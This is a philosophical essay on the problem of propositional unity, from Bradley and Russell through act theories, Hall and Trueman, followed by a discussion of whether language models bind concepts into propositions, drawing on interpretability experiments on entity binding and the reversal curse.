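Adding whatever connects the items does not repair the list. Desdemona has to *stand in* the relation of loving to Cassio, but adding standing-in only gives us a longer list, "Desdemona, loving, Cassio, standing-in". If standing-in needs a further relation to connect it with the other three items, that relation goes on the list too, and something has to connect it in turn. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley raised this difficulty about relations in general in 1893. *Bradley on substance, property, and relation* quotes the passage, in which Bradley compares a relation to a link with two ends, each of which needs "a fresh link" to attach it to the thing that the first link was meant to join.

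In *The Principles of Mathematics*, Russell (1903) found the same pattern in the proposition "A differs from B". Its parts seem to be A, difference and B. We can add that A is the thing that differs and B is the thing it differs from, but the result is "still merely a list of terms".

An endless series need not do any harm. If Desdemona loves Cassio, it follows that the two of them stand in the relation of loving, that they and loving stand in the relation of standing-in, and so on for ever. Russell accepted this, and thought the series would be harmful only if the later steps were part of what the first sentence means, because then we could never finish saying what it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bradley's Regress* lists other replies, such as positing a special kind of relation that is better suited to relating things, or facts that unite their own parts. In 1910 Russell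 answered Bradley directly, saying that a relation enters a complex whole as an "actually relating relation", and not as one more member of a collection (quoted in Perovic 2025, *Notes to Bradley's Regress*). This is reasonable for facts. If Desdemona does love Cassio, her loving him connects them. But she doesn't, and Othello still judges that she does, so something else must hold his judgement together.

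### Russell's propositions and the trouble with falsehood

In 1903 Russell thought that a proposition contains the very things it is about. On this view, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio contains Desdemona, Cassio and the relation of loving, and no words or ideas. It is "essentially a unity", which we destroy if we separate the parts and list them. The verb unites the parts because loving actually relates Desdemona to Cassio in the proposition, whereas in the list it is just a third item. Russell admitted that he could not clearly explain this difference. He took judging to be a relation between two things, a thinker and a proposition.

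If loving actually relates Desdemona to Cassio, however, then Desdemona loves Cassio. The proposition could then exist only if it were true, so Othello, who is wrong, would have nothing to judge. Alford-Duguid and Amijee argue in *Russell on Propositions* that Russell could solve either of his two problems only by making the other worse. He identified true propositions with facts, so whatever unites the fact also unites the proposition, but this leaves nothing to unite the false ones. He could have said that loving unites false propositions differently, but that would weaken the original explanation. Or he could have separated propositions from facts and called a proposition true when a fact corresponds to it, as some of his present-day followers do. They then have to explain how Desdemona, loving and Cassio can make up something other than Desdemona's loving Cassio. Russell instead treated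 truth as a simple property that nobody can analyse. In 1904 he wrote that some propositions are true and some false just as some roses are red and some white, but this comparison doesn't explain what unites the false ones.

He had another reason to distrust propositions, unrelated to their unity. Suppose propositions are objects that we can collect into classes. For each class there is a proposition that all its members are true, and different classes seem to give different propositions. So there are at least as many propositions as classes of propositions. This contradicts Georg Cantor's theorem that any collection has more subclasses than members.

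### Judging without a proposition

By 1910 Russell had decided to do without propositions. *Truth and Falsehood*, a chapter of his *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), starts from the observation that some relations need more than two terms. York is between London and Edinburgh, and in a world with only two places, nothing could be between anything. Russell thought that judging is a relation of this kind. We can write Othello's judgement as

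J(o, d, L, c)

where J is judging, o is Othello, d is Desdemona, L is loving and c is Cassio. One relation holds among all four. Russell compared loving, as it occurs here, to a brick, and judging to the cement. Only if the judgement is true is there a second structure, in which loving is the cement between Desdemona and Cassio. This multiple relation theory deals neatly with error, because Othello's judging really takes place whether or not Desdemona loves anyone.

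It has more trouble with order. Othello might have judged that Cassio loves Desdemona, which we would write J(o, c, L, d). This is a different judgement with the same terms. In 1903 Russell could say that Othello would then be judging a different proposition. Now the difference had to come from the judging, and he said that judging has a "sense" or "direction" and puts its objects in an order. Van der Schaar (2025), in *Russell on Judgment and the Judging Subject*, recounts an objection from G. F. Stout, who had taught Russell at Cambridge. Stout replied that the objects of the judgement are the real Desdemona and the real Cassio, so if Othello's judging arranges them as lover and beloved, it makes Desdemona love Cassio, and Othello cannot be mistaken. Russell could answer that Desdemona merely has an earlier place than Cassio in the relation of judging. But he would then need something to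 connect the earlier place with being the lover, and so far only our habits of notation connect them.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the other famous objection. Russell's formula treats loving as one item among others, so it seems to allow us to replace loving with Iago. The result, J(o, d, Iago, c), would mean that Othello judges that Desdemona Iagos Cassio, which nobody can judge because it is nonsense. *The Prenective View of Propositional Content* (Trueman, 2018) examines the possible replies.

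A defender of Russell might say that the formula reports the silly but intelligible judgement that Iago is a relation between Desdemona and Cassio. The original formula should then report the judgement that loving is a relation between them, but to do so it would need an item it lacks, the general pattern of one thing's being related to another. Russell added this item, which he called the logical form, in an unfinished manuscript of 1913, and the formula became J(o, d, L, c, xRy). But Iago can replace the form as easily as he replaced loving. The form, like standing-in, also needs joining to the other items, and van der Schaar asks how loving could connect with it in Othello's judgement without producing the fact that Desdemona loves Cassio.

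Another response is to rule that only a relation can fill the place after d. As a rule about things, this means that J(o, d, Iago, c) is true only if Iago is a relation. Iago is a man, so the formula is false. Trueman thinks this is too weak, because a false formula still makes sense. When we report a judgement, we express how the world seems to the person who makes it, and if there is no such thing to express, the report should be nonsense. A defender of Russell might dispute this and accept a formula that makes sense but could never be true, but would still have to explain why judging has a place that only relations can fill.

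If the restriction is a rule about words, only a verb could stand in that place, so "Iago" would make the formula ungrammatical, as Trueman wants. But a verb like "loves" has two gaps, one for the lover and one for the beloved, and the only sensible way to fill them here is with "Desdemona" and "Cassio". The formula then becomes J(o, Desdemona loves Cassio). To Russell, this would have looked like a relation between a thinker and a proposition, which he had been trying to avoid. He abandoned the 1913 manuscript because of Wittgenstein's criticisms. In his 1918 lectures he conceded that "loves" has to occur as a verb in a report of Othello's belief, even though Desdemona does not love Cassio, and he called this the puzzle about the nature of belief.

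### Joining as something the thinker does

Alford-Duguid and Amijee point to a neglected problem behind the one about nonsense. Othello could be well acquainted with Desdemona, Cassio and loving, and still not know what to do with them in order to judge anything. Act theories, which Peter Hanks and Scott Soames have developed, treat what the thinker does as basic. *Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment* (Reiland 2019) sets out what these theories have in common. To judge that Arvo Pärt is a composer, you think of Pärt, bring the property of being a composer to mind, and predicate it of him, which is to represent him as a composer. Othello likewise predicates loving of Desdemona and Cassio, in that order. Hanks thinks predicating already commits the thinker, while Soames thinks it is neutral. Both identify propositions with types of act, so two people who judge the same thing perform acts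 of the same type.

This gives a good account of error. Othello can predicate loving of people who don't love each other, much as a clerk can put a letter in the wrong tray. It also explains direction, since predicating loving of Desdemona towards Cassio is a different act from doing it the other way round. It may also help with nonsense. Hanks suggests that bringing a property to mind means giving yourself a rule for sorting things. There could be a rule for sorting pairs of people by whether the first loves the second. Iago is not a rule for sorting anything, so there would be no such act as predicating him. Reiland cautions that this part of the theory is still undeveloped.

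Crawford (2014), in *Propositional or Non-Propositional Attitudes?*, appeals to predication to solve a problem about inference. Suppose Hillary believes that all dogs bark, and Bill believes everything Hillary believes. It follows that Bill believes that all dogs bark. Michael Jubien, who revived Russell's theory in 2001, wanted to explain such inferences without propositions, by referring only to the items that Hillary's belief relates her to. These are the property of being a dog, the property of barking, and the relation that holds between two properties when everything with the first also has the second. But Bill would have a belief about the same items if he believed that everything that barks is a dog. The inference is valid only if the premise about Bill also covers how Hillary puts the items together. Crawford argues that she does this by predicating, and that we can explain the inference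 by generalising over types of predicating.

Jeff Speaks has objected that the bond problem arises again within the act of judging. If Othello's judging is a sequence in which he thinks of Desdemona, thinks of Cassio, brings loving to mind and predicates it, we have a list of acts where Russell had a list of things, and we still need to explain what makes the sequence one judgement. Reiland replies that the earlier acts only prepare for predicating, which has no parts to join. This stops the regress, but only by leaving predicating unexplained. Hanks tries to make predicating less mysterious with his sorting rules, so it matters that nobody has worked them out in detail.

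A separate objection is that propositions are not things people do. Othello represents Desdemona as loving Cassio, but it sounds wrong to say that his act represents her that way. In 2019 Reiland responded by distinguishing an act from its product. Someone can draw hastily and produce an accurate drawing. Similarly, an act of judging produces a judgement, and the judgement, rather than the act, is true or false. He has since changed his mind about products. The objection doesn't undermine the answer to the bond problem, because a philosopher can hold that predicating joins the parts of a judgement without calling the act a proposition.

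### Hall's operation

Hall (2021), in *Unity and Application*, thinks it is a mistake to look for a relation that binds the parts of a proposition. In arithmetic, the successor function takes the number 3 and gives 4. Nobody asks what relation binds the function to 3, because applying a function is an operation, which takes inputs and delivers an output. Hall holds that a similar operation, application, takes a property and a thing and delivers a proposition. He writes the proposition that two is prime as App(f, x), where f is being prime and x is two. With a relation such as loving (L), the order of the inputs matters. App(L, d, c) is the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, and App(L, c, d) is the proposition that Cassio loves Desdemona. Application delivers these propositions whether or not they are true.

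Hall's argument depends on the difference between asking when some items form a proposition and asking what it is for them to form one. He answers "always" to the first question. Once Desdemona, Cassio and loving exist, the proposition exists too, so they don't have to enter into any special relation first. He adds that even a correct answer to the first question would not answer the second. Suppose that two blocks make up something whenever they touch. This condition doesn't rule out that the thing they make up is the number π. Similarly, a condition for the existence of a proposition cannot explain why the proposition is about Desdemona or why it can be false.

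Hall gives principles that govern application rather than defining it in simpler terms. For a proposition to be about Desdemona is for it to be the result of applying some property to her. For two to have the property of being prime is for App(f, x) to be true, where f is that property and x is two. Hanks objects that taking propositions as basic does not advance our understanding, and Jeffrey King says he cannot see how anything could represent the world by its very nature, independently of minds and languages. Hall replies that his critics also leave things unexplained. Soames starts from acts of ascribing and King from facts, and these are already about things in much the way propositions are. Application would explain all these cases together. Hall also thinks truth needs no further explanation, because for the proposition that grass is green to be true is simply for grass to be green.

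Hall is right that a theory has to start somewhere, but Wittgenstein's objection is harder to dismiss. Hall assigns every input a type, and his operation can't apply Iago to Desdemona and Cassio because Iago is the wrong type of thing. Trueman would ask, as he did about Russell, whether this rule makes the attempt nonsensical or only unsuccessful. Hall also solves the problem of direction for propositions but not for thinkers. Even if App(L, d, c) and App(L, c, d) both exist whatever anyone thinks, something about Othello has to make the first, rather than the second, the object of his judgement. Hall leaves this to theories of the attitudes and points out that several of them, including interpretationism, are compatible with his view.

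### A sentence instead of an object

Trueman's own answer begins with grammar. Most philosophers divide the report of Othello's belief like this:

[Othello] believes [that Desdemona loves Cassio]

Here the second bracket names a proposition, and "believes" stands for a relation between Othello and it. Trueman moves one word:

[Othello] believes that [Desdemona loves Cassio]

Now "believes that" joins a name to a sentence. Philosophers call such an expression a prenective because it works like a predicate on the left, where it takes a name, and like a connective such as "and" on the right, where it takes a sentence. Nothing in the belief report refers to a proposition. The speaker uses the sentence "Desdemona loves Cassio" to express what Othello believes.

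Trueman argues for this by asking how propositions have content. If there is such an object as the proposition that Sharon is funny, it says that Sharon is funny. On the usual view, to say something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, so this proposition would have to say that Sharon is funny by being related to itself. But nothing could say anything about Sharon just by being related to itself. A defender of the usual view therefore needs a different account for propositions. She might say that, necessarily, the proposition that Sharon is funny is true if and only if Sharon is funny. This account joins a name (of the proposition) to a sentence, so it already has the form that Trueman recommends. He asks why, if we can explain the content of a proposition this way, we shouldn't explain the content of a belief the same way, without bringing in a proposition.

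On this view, the formula J(o, Desdemona loves Cassio) causes no problem. Its second half is a sentence and doesn't name anything, so no love between Desdemona and Cassio has to exist for Othello to be wrong about it. Reversing the names gives a different sentence. "Othello believes that Desdemona Iagos Cassio" is nonsense because "Desdemona Iagos Cassio" is.

The main cost is in what we can say about shared beliefs. If Simon and Daniel both believe that Sharon is funny, then there is something they both believe. On the usual view, that something is an object. Trueman has to write

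∃p (Simon believes that p and Daniel believes that p)

where "p" takes the place of a sentence and not of a name. Some philosophers think that such generalisations are incoherent, though Trueman says their tradition is dying out. He also admits that "That Sharon is funny is what Simon believes" looks very much like a sentence about an object, and that his reading of it is somewhat unnatural.

His view also raises the question of whose sentence joins the parts. In the report about Othello, it is the speaker's, so we can't learn from the sentence's unity what is going on in Othello. Othello may have an inner sentence of his own, as Fodor thought. Trueman considers a suggestion of this kind by Frank Ramsey, that Othello has mental words for Desdemona, Cassio and loving, combined in his belief box. Trueman replies that this describes a judgement only if we add what the combination means, namely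 that Desdemona loves Cassio, which means using the whole sentence again. Drawing on Wittgenstein, van der Schaar argues more generally that Russell went wrong by starting with reports of other people's beliefs. She thinks we first have to understand what it is to assert "Desdemona loves Cassio" ourselves, and that because Russell skipped this, he treated the sentence inside the report as a mere list.

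### What something needs in order to judge

The rival answers set different conditions for being a judge. On Russell's 1903 view, and on Hall's, Othello must grasp an object, the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, and something about him must determine that he grasps this proposition and not the proposition that Cassio loves Desdemona. On an act theory, he must predicate loving of Desdemona and Cassio, which requires him to be able to think of them and to bring loving to mind separately. A creature that responded to whole situations without singling out anything in them would therefore not be judging. Trueman's account requires the least. It must be true to say "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio", and the speaker must use a meaningful sentence to say it, but the account leaves open whether an inner sentence, an act or a pattern of behaviour makes it true.

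## Do language models form propositions or only associate words?

When a chatbot writes "Desdemona loves Cassio", it puts three words in order, but this doesn't show that anything inside it joins what the words stand for. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks nothing inside a chatbot does this. In a June 2025 conversation with Richard Dawkins, he said that chatbots make things up because neural networks blend things that tend to occur together in their training text, which makes their output plausible but not always factual. He said there is "nothing in there corresponding to a proposition", such as that the capital of France is Paris.

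### Mácha's argument

The philosopher Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, turns Pinker's remark into an argument. He gives two reasons why a language model might produce falsehoods. The first is that it has no reliable source of truth, because its training text contains mistakes and users may mislead it. The second, he thinks, is that it could not represent truths properly even if its training text contained nothing else. He argues that a system has to represent truth to avoid falsehood, and that this requires representing propositions, the things that are true or false. But language models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth belongs to whole sentences or propositions.

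Language models start with a separate vector for each token, but it doesn't follow that they only associate words. English words also have individual meanings, and a word such as "Canberra" is neither true nor false, yet English sentences can be. Whether a model forms propositions depends on whether it combines the words. Attention brings together information from different tokens, so only the starting vectors represent tokens separately. Experiments are needed to show whether the later vectors combine this information as a proposition would or merely mix it.

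False output is also weak evidence that a model does not form propositions. Othello judges something false about Desdemona, and he could not do so without representing it. Mácha himself says that representing propositions is necessary but not sufficient for avoiding errors. A model could represent propositions and still invent facts, for instance because posttraining rewarded it for always giving an answer.

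Mácha's better evidence comes from attempts to correct models. In 2021 De Cao and colleagues adjusted a model that had completed "The capital of Namibia is" with "Namibia". The adjusted model answered "Windhoek", but it had also become less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. Mácha infers that the model has no dedicated place for a fact. But he concedes that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. This is a large concession, because his claim that models lack propositions becomes an objection to how they store them.

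Mácha would like to give each atomic proposition a separate vector. He takes the term from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where atomic propositions are independent: the truth of one never settles the truth of another. Engineers could then correct a proposition about Windhoek without changing one about Moscow. Mácha admits that such a model would need far more vectors than the roughly 50,000 tokens current models handle. He also reports that Wittgenstein gave up on atomic propositions after noticing that even very simple propositions can exclude each other. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" cannot both be true.

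A space of 5,120 dimensions, the size of one recent Qwen model's, has room for only 5,120 independent vectors, so he is wrong to say that every vector in a model's space is independent of every other. An undivided vector for "Desdemona loves Cassio" would also share no parts with the vector for "Cassio loves Desdemona". Fodor proposed inner sentences with reusable words to explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can think the other.

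### "Lucie is high risk"

In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever imagine a credit-scoring system whose output about an applicant is "Lucie is high risk". Suppose a theory of content has established that one part of the output refers to Lucie and another to the property of being high risk. A blank form might carry labels for both, to show an official whom to assess and for what, without classifying anyone. The output is true or false only if it also predicates high risk of Lucie.

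Cappelen and Dever start from act theories, on which predicating is something a thinker does, and ask what could make a computer's output an act of predication. They suggest that its function could, much as Millikan explains a state's content by what the state is for. For example, engineers may have kept a design because its outputs sorted loan applicants by risk, which let the bank lend accordingly. Putting "Lucie" together with "high risk" would then have the function of classifying her as high risk, a function that the labels on the blank form don't have.

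This extends the teleosemantic approach from the parts of a sentence to their combination, without requiring the system to have anything like a human's intention to classify. It has the same difficulty with chatbots, since the function of combining "Canberra" with "capital" might only be to continue a text well. Function also doesn't explain how a system processing two applicants connects high risk with Lucie and not with the other one, so we need to look at the mechanism to explain that.

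### Chalmers on finding propositions

Chalmers agrees with Mácha that propositions matter but is more hopeful about finding them in existing systems. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough. If a tool detects that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He therefore proposes thought logging as a long-term goal, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes and their contents. The log of a chess program might begin with the goal of winning, continue with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and end with the goal of making that move. If a system that believes that Canberra is the capital also believes that Canberra is the capital or pigs can fly, and likewise for any other alternative, it has endlessly many beliefs and no log could be complete. Chalmers suggests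 recording only the active attitudes, or the most significant ones.

Chalmers finds each of the current methods useful but incomplete. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that describe a model's activations using a few active units out of a very large number. One that researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, with about 100 active at a time. This is close to a log of concepts, but Chalmers rules out a separate unit for every proposition. Models that reason in writing produce whole sentences, but these are often inaccurate about what led to the answer.

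Another method, causal tracing, locates the activations that matter most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can then edit the model so that it outputs "Rome" instead, and it will also generate advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". If the edit had replaced one proposition with another, we would expect this completion to change too.

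Chalmers sees more promise in a method that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt published in 2024. They train one probe to recognise names in a model's activations and another to recognise countries. A third detects which name goes with which country. They then combine the three results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers suggests combining these probes with sparse autoencoders, which could supply a much wider range of concepts. The method works only if a model's activations record which concepts belong together.

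### Markers that tie a person to a place

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) provides the basic evidence that language models form propositions. Feng and Steinhardt gave Meta's LLaMA model short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model must connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, though the text mentions both countries. They proposed that the model adds matching markers to its activations for "Alice" and "France", and a different pair of matching markers to those for "Bob" and "Thailand", and that when a question mentions Bob, it retrieves the country whose marker matches his.

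They tested this by estimating the difference between the two countries' markers, averaged over 500 samples, and then swapping the markers inside the model without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as one would expect if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the markers on the names as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Markers can also work outside the task they come from. In a version with three people, markers from texts about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

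A model that only registered which words occur together would not behave like this, because the swap changed the pairing but left the words and their order the same. But these texts contained only two or three pairs, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found less clear-cut results with lists of up to 20.

They asked how a model answers "What does Tim love?" after the list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". It might look up the fourth item in the list, look up whatever goes with Tim, or follow a pointer directly to the word "tea". To tell these apart, they ran the model on another list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activations at the end of that question into the first run. If the copied activations mean "the second item", the model should now answer "jam". If they mean "whatever goes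 with Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they point to the word "pie", it should answer "pie".

All three answers occurred. When a small Gemma model was given lists of 20, position decided its answers near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring places in the list. A formula combining the three methods predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for position alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

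This differs from Fodor's picture, in which an inner sentence either has "Tim" as its subject or doesn't. The positional signal in these models gradually blurs as the list gets longer. But people also remember the beginning and end of a list best, so a blurred memory for who loves what can't by itself show that a system lacks beliefs.

When a person is related to several places, knowing that the person and a place go together doesn't tell you which relation connects them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, while Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm. In two models with 8 billion parameters, they found that the activations for the places form a grid. One coordinate gives the person and the other gives the relation, each by order of mention. When they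 shifted the relation coordinate by one step, the score of the original answer fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. So the models keep track of which relation connects Jose with Berlin. The relation coordinate records only something like "second relation", so the information that this relation is *living in* must come from elsewhere in the model.

Models don't seem to keep all their information about a described situation in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was given texts about objects in boxes. Probes of its activations at the last token didn't find a consistent record of what was in all the boxes. The Othello model, in which probes can read the state of every square on the board, may in this respect be a poor guide to how a chatbot handles ordinary text.

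### Who did what to whom

A model that has matched Alice with France doesn't also need to know which lives in which, because a country can't live in a person. Othello's case is harder, because Desdemona and Cassio can each love the other. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested this harder kind of case in *A Bag of Concepts?*, using pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, either of whom might treat the other. They varied the word order and used active, passive and other constructions, so that the doctor could be the one who acted or the one acted on, wherever the word "doctor" came in the sentence.

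Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a part of the activations that they called a workspace. It contains concepts that a special tool can translate into words. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. Dawlah and colleagues wanted to know whether the workspace also records who did what to whom.

For the most part, the workspace doesn't show who did what to whom. A probe given all the activations at the end of a sentence identified the roles correctly about 98% of the time in each of three models. Given only the workspace, it was right 57 to 59% of the time, slightly less often than when given a random slice of the activations of the same size. Anyone who reads only the workspace would find *doctor*, *nurse* and *treat* without learning who treated whom. Chalmers warned about this situation.

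The high figure should be read with caution, because it comes from probes that were trained and tested on the same pair of words. Probes trained on doctors and nurses and on teachers and students did worse than chance on drivers and passengers when applied to activations at the end of the sentence, and were right 59 to 64% of the time when applied to activations at the noun itself. The experiment therefore didn't find a general marker for the one who acts. Yet when asked who had acted, the models answered correctly in 79%, 88% and 99% of cases, so something in them must distinguish the doctor's treating the nurse from the nurse's treating the doctor. Attempts to change the roles by steering the activations failed, but the edits may have been too weak. Direction is the part of the bond problem that troubled Russell most, and researchers have the least complete mechanism for it.

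### Facts that work in one direction

All these experiments concern facts given to a model in its prompt. Models handle facts learned in training differently. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when the question starts from B, which they called the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, give the example of a model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" but fails to complete "Mary Stone's husband is".

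Tests that simply reverse a sentence can overstate what the model gets wrong. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" changes meaning when the two illnesses are swapped. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that a fair test must use the proper inverse of a relation, such as *husband of* for *wife of*, not just swap the names.

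The failure persists even when a model could learn from its training data that the relation is reversible. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. Many of the facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy in the other direction was close to 0%. It rose to 45% on the facts about celebrities with a method that hides words in a first copy of the sentence and has the model complete a second copy. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the training never required the model to predict the first name in the sentence.

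Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the models that had overcome the problem. If such a model stored a single fact and used it in both directions, its activations for the two directions should be close together, but they were far apart. In the model with the hidden words, a simple probe also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. The models seem to have stored a separate entry for each direction. The probe could detect only linear links, so a more complicated link between the entries might still exist.

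Researchers disagree about the cause of reversal failures. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes them to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations, because training on both orders largely removes the problem. This would explain why chatbots rarely have trouble with Canberra, which many texts mention both before and after "the capital of Australia". Wang and Sun think the cause goes deeper, because standard networks learned to reverse facts well when every person and relation had a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They suspect that with ordinary names, a model doesn't properly connect its representation of Mary Stone as the person a sentence starts with to its representation of her as the answer it has to predict.

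This failure to recall a fact in reverse is the best experimental support for Pinker. A model that can name Mary Stone when asked about Tom Smith, but not the other way round, seems to have stored a one-way association between the names rather than the proposition that they are married. But people also recall some things more easily in one direction, such as the alphabet, and failing to retrieve a belief is different from lacking it. The same models can often answer in both directions when the fact is in the prompt. The evidence for something like a proposition is therefore stronger for occurrent belief, in a model's activations during a conversation, than for standing belief, in its trained weights.

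### Which bond problem the experiments address

Hall's theory left open what makes it true that Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio and not that Cassio loves Desdemona. Researchers can investigate the corresponding question directly in a machine, and they have a partial answer. If swapping two markers makes the model place Alice in Bangkok instead of Paris, then the markers are part of what made it place her in Paris. The results are also somewhat encouraging for act theorists, who require a judge to think of the parts separately before joining them. Feng and Steinhardt could replace the activations for one country with those for another without changing Alice's.

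The markers connect the activations for "Alice" and "France" only because later layers compare the markers and produce an answer accordingly. On their own, the activations and their matching markers are just another list, like "Desdemona, loving, Cassio, standing-in". The joining is therefore an operation rather than a further ingredient, as Hall and the act theorists would expect. But a cloakroom attendant also performs an operation when he matches the number on a ticket with the number on a coat, and the ticket and coat together are neither true nor false. To show that a matched pair in a model is different, we would need a theory of content for its parts and an account of predication such as Cappelen and Dever's. The experimenters assume both when they decode a pair as "Greg lives in Italy".

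Measuring activations could not settle whether propositions exist, or how a false one could be a unified whole. Hall, who believes in propositions, and Trueman, who doesn't, could both accept every result about markers and describe it in their own terms.

The binding experiments also used plain statements. A model that read "Suppose that Alice lives in France" would have to make the same connection between person and country to answer questions about the supposition. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit the text, but they explain in a footnote that this is only shorthand.

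## Does the attitude taken help fix what is judged?

Most philosophers would not be surprised that a supposition about Alice calls for the same connections as a plain statement, because they think a supposition and a belief can have exactly the same content. Mendelovici's *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* describes the usual view, on which attitude and content vary independently, so people can believe, doubt, suppose or want the same thing. If this is right, researchers can first find out what a machine's state is about and then ask whether the state is a belief. Some philosophers reject this order because they think nothing is true or false until someone takes a stand.

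### The argument from "if"

The main argument for the usual view comes from Frege, and Peter Geach made it famous in the 1960s. Imagine a traveller who reasons like this:

If Canberra is the capital of Australia, the French embassy is there.
Canberra is the capital of Australia.
So the French embassy is there.

She claims that Canberra is the capital in the second line but not in the first. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital could also say the first line. If the claim were part of what the words mean, they would mean one thing in the second line and something else after "if", and the reasoning would equivocate, like "If Ann is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ann is at the bank; so her feet are wet", where "bank" means a river bank in the first premise and a place to cash cheques in the second. But the traveller's reasoning is obviously valid, so the words must have the same content in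 both lines, and the force must come from what she does with them.

The same goes for thought. The traveller might suppose that Canberra is the capital, work out where the embassy would be, and then look in an atlas and come to believe it. What she now believes must be the same thing she supposed, because otherwise she could not have learned anything about the embassy from the atlas.

This shows that a clause can keep its content where nobody asserts it. The opposing view could still be right, because such contents might not exist if nobody ever asserted or judged anything.

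### Hanks on commitment

Soames and Hanks are both act theorists, but they disagree about what someone does when she predicates of Canberra the property of being the capital. Soames thinks she only entertains the proposition that Canberra is the capital, while Hanks thinks she judges that it is.

Reiland (2019), in *Predication and the Frege-Geach Problem*, explains Hanks's reasons with an example about sorting marbles. If you are sorting marbles by colour and put a green one on the red pile, you have done something incorrect. But it would not be incorrect if putting it there did not amount to taking a position on its colour. Hanks thinks predicating works the same way. Ghalbi (2023), in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation*, sets out the argument in steps. Suppose someone predicates of Sydney the property of being the capital. Her act is false, so it is incorrect, so she has made a mistake.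 Nobody can make a mistake about whether Sydney is the capital without taking a position on it, so her act was not neutral.

Reiland finds this convincing, but a defender of Soames could question whether falsity implies a mistake. Someone who supposes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, to work out where the embassies would be, supposes something false without making a mistake. Hanks has to say that she is not simply predicating, and he faces a similar difficulty with "not", "or" and "if".

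Take the judgement that Canberra is not the capital. For Hanks, this means predicating untruth of the proposition that Canberra is the capital. But he takes propositions to be types of judgement, and he thinks that we get hold of one by making the judgement. Adapting Reiland's notation, we can write the result as

⊢ ⟨ ⊢ ⟨Canberra, being the capital⟩, being untrue ⟩

where each ⊢ is an act of predicating that commits the thinker. Someone who denies that Canberra is the capital would therefore have to judge that it is. Someone who thinks that the capital is either Canberra or Sydney would have to judge that it is Canberra and also that it is Sydney.

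Hanks, in *On cancellation*, acknowledges that his theory leads to this problem. His solution is that words such as "not", "or" and "if" create a context that cancels the commitment. "And" does not, since someone who judges that Canberra is the capital and that Sydney is larger does judge both. With ~ for cancellation, the denial becomes

⊢ ⟨ ~⊢ ⟨Canberra, being the capital⟩, being untrue ⟩

In both lines of her reasoning, the traveller likewise predicates of Canberra that it is the capital, so she does not equivocate. The "if" in the first line cancels her commitment to its being the capital.

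### Does cancellation work?

In 2013 Reiland argued that Hanks faces a dilemma. If cancelling removes the predicating altogether, nothing connects Canberra with the property of being the capital, and "if" has no content to apply to. If cancelling removes only the commitment, and what remains still represents Canberra as the capital, then Soames was right that representing doesn't require commitment.

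Hanks replied that cancelled predication is "more than predication, not less". He modelled this on Michael Dummett's view that an actor who says "Canberra is the capital" on stage is acting out an assertion, which involves no less than making one, and that the theatre changes the significance of everything he says. Reiland takes the comparison to mean that someone who denies that Canberra is the capital does make the inner judgement that it is, but we don't hold her to it. He objects that we know why nobody holds an actor to his lines, whereas nothing comparable explains why the word "not" should have this effect. Hanks could say that the effect is part of the word's meaning, but he would then need to explain that meaning. Reiland also finds it incredible that everyone who denies something contradicts herself and we don't mind.

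The charge of contradiction depends on Reiland's reading. In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, Hanks describes cancellation as a context in which someone can predicate without judging or asserting. This description removes the contradiction but brings back the dilemma, because predicating without judging sounds like what Soames had in mind. Hanks's best answer may be that cancelled predicating depends on the ordinary kind, much as there could be no stage weddings if nobody got married. He would then be claiming that neutral content is derivative, which is weaker than his claim in the same abstract that it is incoherent.

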